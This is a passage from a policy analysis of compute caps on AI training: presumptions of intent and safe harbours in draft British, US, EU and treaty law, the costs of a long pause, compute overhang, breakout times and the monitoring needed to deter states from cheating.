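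Section 8(3) of the British draft has a fair chance of meeting this standard, because a company can bring contrary evidence and its breach has to be connected to the risk. But the British offence carries a possible life sentence, a far heavier penalty than the fine in *Salabiaku*. Section 8(2) is more vulnerable because it does not mention contrary evidence.

British judges might solve the problem by interpreting the draft narrowly. In *R v Lambert* (2001), a man charged with an offence that carried up to life imprisonment claimed not to know that his bag contained cocaine. Most of the judges in the House of Lords thought he should only have to present some evidence for his claim, which the prosecution would then have to disprove. A court could read section 22(2) the same way.

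In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), David Sandstrom admitted killing a woman but denied having the purpose or knowledge that the charge required. The judge told the jury that the law "presumes that a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts". The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the judgment against him. Jurors could have taken the presumption as conclusive, or as requiring Sandstrom to prove that he lacked intent. Either reading would have relieved the state of its duty to prove every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt.

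An American criminal statute that copied MIRI's clause would probably fail for the same reason, as would a softer version that made a carmaker prove it was not aiming at superintelligence. A judge could still tell jurors that they may, but need not, infer such an aim from a huge, secret training run. MIRI's own clause avoids the problem because it governs how countries treat one another and does not decide anyone's guilt in court.

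Congress could also avoid presumptions by making an oversized run a serious crime in itself. Prosecutors would then have to prove the size of the run and whatever knowledge the statute required, but nothing about superintelligence. The Sanders–Casar bill takes this approach during its pause. The driving model's developer would not face a false charge of seeking superintelligence, but its staff could still face up to 20 years in prison if the pause covered the model. A legislature that thinks this too harsh would have to set a lower penalty for breaking the cap.

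### The European presumption

Presumptions are easier to justify when they lead to extra duties instead of prison. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP "shall be presumed" to have high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The model's developer has to assess and reduce its systemic risks, which are large-scale risks such as those to public safety.

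The developer can contest this under the European Commission's *Article 52* by sending arguments with its notification to show that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) place the burden of producing evidence on the developer. They call for benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, and strongly advise adding details such as the model's design, size and training data. The Commission must give the developer a hearing before rejecting its arguments.

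The test compares a model with the most advanced ones, so the presumption partly makes up for an outdated threshold. As leading developers train better models, a model trained with just over 10^25 FLOP falls further behind, and its developer has a better case for exemption. But the Commission has to examine these cases one at a time, which is slow if there are tens of models.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with changes such as better algorithms. The threshold was still 10^25 in the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026.

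Staying below 10^25 FLOP does not keep a model out of the systemic-risk category if it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and the developer can ask for a reassessment six months later if it has new reasons. The developer of the research model could therefore face new duties, but not a conviction for having trained it.

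The guidelines are just as flexible about narrow models like the driving model. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. But a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. Conversely, a model below 10^23 FLOP counts as general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

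The EU can be flexible because it can correct many of its mistakes. If the Commission wrongly accepts a company's arguments, it can designate the model later. MIRI's coalition might not be able to correct the mistake of wrongly accepting an excuse for an oversized run. Someone who thinks that risk is serious has a reason to prefer an assumption that developers cannot contest, at least for the decision to stop a run.

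### Aguirre's lower line

Aguirre proposes a compute-based safe harbour, but only from the strict liability he wants for highly autonomous, general and capable AI. If a model stayed below a certain amount of compute, people it harmed would have to prove that its developer was at fault, as in an ordinary American negligence case.

Aguirre would set the limit for this safe harbour to at most a tenth of his caps, or 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^19 FLOP per second for running the model. A company could still legally train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but it would have to pay for any harm the model caused unless it qualified for another safe harbour.

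The compute safe harbour would be cheap to use, because a developer would only have to supply credible estimates of its training compute and maximum inference rate. To claim that a model was narrow, passive or reliably controllable, a developer would need a safety case (a structured argument supported by evidence) and the approval of an agency or accredited auditor. A small company might not be able to afford both.

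The developer of the research model would qualify for the compute harbour, but someone harmed by the model could still sue the developer for negligence and use the test results as evidence. Aguirre also wants judges to be able to halt work that endangers the public, and his outline does not exempt developers who use a safe harbour. A much larger driving model, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, would be too big for the compute harbour but could qualify as narrow. A driving model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP would break the cap even if it was narrow.

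The gap between the harbour and the cap also allows some time for algorithms to improve. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, it would be about 2.1 years before models trained at the harbour line could match the most capable models the cap allowed on the first day. If it fell tenfold a year, it would be one year.

### For and against a safe harbour

Under the British draft, a company training a general coding model might not know until afterwards whether it had materially improved the model's hacking ability. With a safe harbour, a researcher, lender or insurer could find out from one calculation whether a project was legally safe. Developers that did not fear prosecution for a surprising result would also have less reason to hide it.

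A safe harbour, however, would give developers an obvious incentive to train right up to the limit and then look for improvements that the count leaves out, such as distillation or better software around the model. Every gap in the counting rule would also become a defence to the outcome offence. If officials counted each run separately, a developer could split a large amount of post-training into eleven small runs and be immune from prosecution for whatever it produced.

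A full safe harbour would also remove the deterrent in cases where the cap had failed. Suppose a company with a worldwide turnover of £10 billion expects to earn £150 million from a model that it suspects is dangerous. The maximum fine under the British draft would be £1 billion. If the company has a 20% chance of paying it, the expected fine is £200 million, which is more than the model would earn, but a safe harbour would reduce the expected fine to zero.

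As algorithms improved, a safe harbour would also protect increasingly dangerous work unless officials kept lowering the cap. It would give companies another reason to resist reductions, because each one would expose them to prosecution for work that had been protected the year before.

These objections seem decisive against complete immunity, at least for anyone who accepts the case for banning superintelligence. They are weaker against Aguirre's version, which still allows negligence claims and court orders.

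### Lists in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a broad ban and also lists particular chemicals, but a chemical's absence from the lists is no defence. Under the convention's "general-purpose criterion", any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities held are consistent with that purpose. The lists, called schedules, mainly determine what countries have to declare and let inspectors check. Chlorine is not on any schedule, because industry uses huge amounts of it, but using it as a weapon is illegal.

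The Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet scientists developed in secret, show why this arrangement matters. In March 2018, someone used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The agent was not on the convention's schedules at the time. Members agreed to add Novichok agents in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020. The attack was still a prohibited use of a chemical weapon, but if the schedules had been a safe harbour, the people responsible could have argued that the treaty did not cover their poison.

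A country may hold up to a tonne in total of the most tightly controlled chemicals for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, so possessing a scheduled chemical does not by itself prove a violation either.

An AI law could similarly use a compute cap to decide which projects need permission and inspection, and a separate test to decide who has violated the ban. The research model's developer could not then use staying under the cap as a defence. The driving model's developer would have broken the cap, but a court would not treat it as having tried to build a superintelligence.

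The reference to quantities is also useful because quantity is evidence of purpose. A company that stores tonnes of a nerve-agent ingredient but sells nothing made from it would need to explain why. So would a carmaker that says its driving model needs 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses 10^26. The weight of the evidence depends on the explanation.

The comparison with chemical weapons is imperfect, because people who fill shells with chlorine know they are making weapons, while a developer might create a dangerous system when trying to build a better coding assistant. An AI ban that depended only on purpose would not cover that developer, so it would also need a rule about recklessness or dangerous abilities. Such a rule would bring back much of the uncertainty that a safe harbour is meant to remove.

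### Conditional protection

Legislators could reduce that uncertainty without granting full immunity. For example, they could create a safe harbour that ends when the developer learns of dangerous test results. The research model's developer would be protected for the training, but once it saw the results it would have to stop work, secure the model and tell officials. A developer could keep its protection by not testing, so the law could protect only developers that ran a prescribed set of tests.

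It would also have to specify which results end the protection. Most coding models would lose it if any sign of hacking ability were enough, but waiting until a model could overpower a government would be far too late. Thresholds like those in section 13(3) of the British draft could fall between these extremes, though officials would have to keep them up to date as well.

The British draft includes something close to a conditional safe harbour. Section 23 requires the Home Secretary to set up a self-reporting scheme within six months of the bill becoming law, so that fear of being charged does not deter people from reporting accidents. People who report would have to show that they had taken prescribed measures to avoid an offence. Their protection would therefore depend on precautions and honesty, and staying under a compute limit would matter only if the regulations made it one of those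 measures.

A safe harbour could also expire at each scheduled revision of the cap. If officials failed to agree on a new cap, the old one would still apply, but staying under it would no longer protect anyone from the outcome offence. Companies that wanted certainty would then have a reason to push for a revision instead of blocking it. A short period between revisions, such as six months, would also leave less time for better algorithms to weaken the cap before the protection ended. The law would need a rule for unfinished runs, since a company might start a very long one the day before its protection expired. The rule could protect work done before the expiry date and require new permission to continue.

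Perhaps the most useful compromise is to protect developers who stay under the limit from punishment, while still letting officials order them to stop. The British draft's emergency directions already apply to companies that have broken no rule, and Aguirre's injunctions could work similarly. Officials could then make the research model's developer shut it down without sending anyone to prison. The developer would lose what it had spent on training, about $500,000 for a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP at MIRI's estimated prices. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, the loss could reach $1 billion, which would give a company a strong incentive to hide the results.

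## Costs of a falling limit and the risk of a sudden jump

A compute cap also has downsides for people who never come near breaking it. They forgo the benefits of better AI, and they face a new danger if the cap ends suddenly or a government defies it.

### What people could still do

Under the MIRI draft, existing models would stay in use, so chatbots, coding assistants and translation services would keep working. People would mainly lose the larger general-purpose models that developers would otherwise have trained, and the benefits of most research on better training methods.

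Lowering the cap further restricts what developers can legally build, unless they can use methods that have improved at the same rate. MIRI's draft allows only approved methods in the larger legal runs. If officials lowered the cap each year to offset secret progress, honest developers would have to use old methods with less compute, and their new models would be worse than the previous year's.

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that people would lose "surprisingly little" without superintelligence, because biologists and physicists could do much of the same work with good AI tools. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". His cap is much higher than MIRI's, so he has more reason for optimism. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, supports restraint on AI development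 but expects people to lose more from it than Aguirre hopes.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives illustrative figures for the cost of a short delay. In its model, AI would normally take 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The cheapest policy that keeps the monthly risk of catastrophe below a set ceiling begins with 7.5 months of safety research. Under this policy, customers lose about half the value of AI services over two years, but only 4.1% over five years, because progress resumes. A cap that lasted decades would not allow this recovery.

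Delay could also lead to deaths that safe superintelligence could have prevented. Carlsmith estimates that about 0.75% of people die each year, and that catastrophes unrelated to AI, such as engineered pandemics, have a 0.1% annual chance of destroying civilisation's future. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, he calculates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by at least some threshold between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety research could easily achieve that for some years, though maybe not for decades. Nick Bostrom, whose analysis he discusses, considers only people now alive and favours a delay of a few years at most.

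Scher and colleagues want to be ready for a halt lasting decades, because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. They accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but fear it would not be enough. On Carlsmith's reasoning, a decades-long halt makes sense only if researchers keep making progress throughout it.

### The chip industry

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Much of that money goes into AI data centres. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, 100,000 H100s could finish the largest legal training run in about seven hours, so few companies would need a cluster that size for training.

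AI companies could still use their chips to run existing models. Aguirre expects the AI industry to remain enormous, with companies making smaller systems better and more specialised. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Those costs depend largely on how much of the planned spending is based on the expectation that models will keep improving. If customers kept buying AI services anyway, the industry would lose less, but it would also keep installing chips that someone could later use for training.

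### Compute overhang

Compute overhang is unused hardware and methods that would allow a sudden jump in capability if a cap ended. Suppose the largest training run before a ban used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as Grok 4's did, and the cap then lasted three years. The economist Li Gan assumes in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) that installed computing capacity doubles every six months, which would make it 64 times larger after three years. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, they would be 27 times as efficient by then. The first unrestricted run could therefore be equivalent to using 1,728 times (64 × 27) as much compute as the largest earlier run.

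With the cap, the whole increase in capability could arrive at once. Developers might otherwise have made the same progress through a series of models, and people could have adapted to each one.

For this to happen, companies have to keep buying chips that they can't use for large training runs, and researchers have to keep finding better methods. A cap gives both groups less reason to do so. If the stock of chips only doubled in three years and methods improved by 30% a year, the jump would be about 4.4-fold. Barnett doubts that a cap alone would slow research that much. MIRI's restrictions on research would shrink the overhang further if they worked, but its draft provides for tracking new chips without limiting the number that companies may install.

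A sudden jump also requires developers to be able to use their accumulated chips and methods quickly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, warns that developers who were confident that an agreement would expire on a known date could use the remaining time to prepare. Something similar happened with the naval limits of the 1920s and 1930s. Japan began designing the battleship *Yamato* in 1934, while a limit of 35,000 tons was in force, and started building it in 1937, after the limit had expired. The ship was nearly twice that size and took four years to build, but a developer with enough chips could finish a huge training run in weeks.

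A pause that ends in a sudden jump may still be less dangerous than no pause if safety research continues during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe with no pause. A year-long pause that moves research compute into safety cuts this to 15% if the developer then resumes at its old pace, or to 20% if it resumes with its full share of the larger stock of chips. The two pauses start about six weeks apart, so the comparison is inexact, but in this model the jump cancels only a small part of the benefit.

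That result depends on an assumed rate of safety progress and on pausing early. With the usual amount of safety research, starting a pause after about month 16 of the 18 increases the risk, because people are then living with an already dangerous model and there is little danger left to prevent from further development.

Governments could also lift the cap gradually. If they raised it tenfold every six months, they would need about three years to get from 10^24 FLOP to the equivalent of the 1,728-fold jump, and they could stop if a new model alarmed them. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for safe development. Such conditions have little precedent, since none of the arms-control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed specifies criteria for ending the whole agreement.

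Carlsmith also prefers approval in stages, but notes that an international body might need to see an American company's most valuable secrets to judge whether the company's next model is safe. The United States would expect those secrets to leak to China. Staged approval would also do nothing about the overhang if the agreement collapsed or a government broke it.

### Breaking out of the agreement

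*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) defines breakout time as how long an actor would take to carry out a particular prohibited activity, and lists its length as an open research question. For a ban on superintelligence, breakout time depends on how much computation the first superintelligence needs and how much hardware the violator already has.

Suppose the training run needs 10^27 FLOP when the agreement begins, and a government has 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed. Suppose also that methods improve threefold a year and the number of chips grows fourfold a year, the rate Gan assumes for compute. The table shows how long the training run would take if the government started immediately or waited.

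| What changes during the agreement | Start now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 292 days | 292 days | 292 days | 292 days |
| Methods improve | 292 days | 97 days | 32 days | 11 days |
| Chips accumulate | 292 days | 73 days | 18 days | 5 days |
| Both | 292 days | 24 days | 2 days | 4 hours |

Lowering the cap doesn't lengthen any of these times, because a government that is breaking the agreement ignores the cap. That government also doesn't need to put all its chips in one conspicuous site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that a state that already has the chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips each and train a model across several of them. Twenty such clusters would hold the 100,000 chips in the example.

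The MIRI draft allows chips to remain so that people can keep using AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this may make breakout time too short. They say that if governments instead dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. Dismantling only data centres would gain much less time. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, according to Finke.

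Without the chips, however, people would lose most of the AI services they already use. Scher and colleagues would keep the chips because they are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would stop a violator. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project in other ways. Sanctions are unlikely to stop a 32-day run, so governments would probably have to threaten sabotage or attack, and inspectors would have to detect the run almost immediately.

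Gan's model estimates how much monitoring would deter cheating. In the model, the leading country pauses, and a country six months behind decides whether to advance secretly. At first, the second country would need 12 months to catch up. After two years, it would need only 5.74 months because compute has accumulated, even though neither country's models have improved.

Let w be the time available to respond and m the average number of times a month that monitors would detect cheating. To deter a violation, m has to be at least

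ln((B − R) ÷ (C − R)) ÷ w

where B is the payoff from a successful breakout, C from cooperating and R from an open race. With Gan's illustrative payoffs of 3.2, 2.5 and 1, the top of the fraction is 0.383, so a 12-month window requires m to be about 0.032. As the window shrinks, monitoring has to improve, until it costs more than the countries gain by cooperating. In the main example this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

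These dates depend on invented payoffs, but the model also shows that preventing a violation takes far more monitoring than deterring one. At the minimum level of monitoring needed for deterrence, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 5% at the start would take about four and a half times the most monitoring the countries would be willing to pay for. Deterrence alone is therefore not enough for anyone who thinks, as Scher and colleagues do, that one successful violation could cause human extinction.

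Carlsmith gives a reason for more optimism. In his example, the risk of extinction is 10% if both countries go slowly and 50% if one builds superintelligence alone. A government that believed those numbers might not want to cheat, no matter how weak the monitoring was. Gan instead assumes that a successful breakout is the best outcome for the country that achieves it. Deterrence is most needed for leaders who don't take the risk seriously.

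An agreement to stop installing new chips would be a compromise between dismantling chips and letting them accumulate. In Gan's model, the response time shrinks because compute grows, so the agreement would remove that cause. It would also limit the overhang and leave today's AI services running. But chip makers would lose most of their business, and better methods would still shorten the time a violator needed.

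A government might also leave the agreement openly. Finke recommends letting countries withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, so that they could respond if a country outside the agreement began building a large data centre. After a year of better methods, the run in the example would take less time than this notice period, so the remaining members would have to decide quickly whether to resume their own development.

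### Who controls the computers

To enforce a falling cap, officials would have to control ever smaller clusters, and eventually computers that ordinary people own. Supporters often compare controls on AI chips with those on uranium. Critics reply that governments can monitor uranium at a power station without monitoring anyone who uses the electricity, whereas AI chips are general-purpose tools. To tell whether someone is using them for a forbidden purpose, officials may have to inspect the work of companies, universities and private citizens. Some critics doubt that any technical method could detect the dangerous work without invading everyone else's privacy. They fear that whoever ran such a system could use it to hold power permanently, especially if democracy were already weakening.

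Another objection is that a ban lasting many decades might require something close to a world government, with police powers everywhere, because any country that defected could become extremely rich and training would keep getting cheaper. Even a ban meant to be short might last. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Germany suspended its older nuclear reactors for three months and later abandoned nuclear power. Fear of an overhang could also prolong a cap, because the larger the jump officials expected, the more reluctant they would be to lift it.

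Carlsmith takes the danger seriously but distinguishes between kinds of control. A national regulator can tell companies to stop without building AI itself, as America's aviation regulator certifies aircraft without making them. He worries more about an international regime that puts all AI development into one project, or about one country using military superiority to impose the rules. He also calls the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody is secretly researching algorithms "extremely scary", much more so than controls on chips. He thinks controls on compute could hold for at least a few years, but doubts a ban could last for decades.

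Scher and colleagues reply, as they do for research restrictions, that the present race could concentrate power far more. They add that their agreement would give countries time to build institutions that could share the power safely. They note that governments already restrict nuclear research, inspect nuclear facilities and conduct extensive surveillance. They think narrow legal powers, shared international control and transparency could reduce the risk of abuse.

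This reply is strong if the alternative is an unrestrained race to build a superintelligence that its owners can control, but weaker if the alternative is a pause of two or three years, which officials could enforce mainly at large data centres. The longer a falling cap lasts, the more the critics' objection applies.

A sunset clause, which Carlsmith mentions as one safeguard, would end the officials' powers on a fixed date unless governments renewed them. But it would also give developers a date to prepare for, and if the powers lapsed, they could use all the chips and methods they had accumulated by then.
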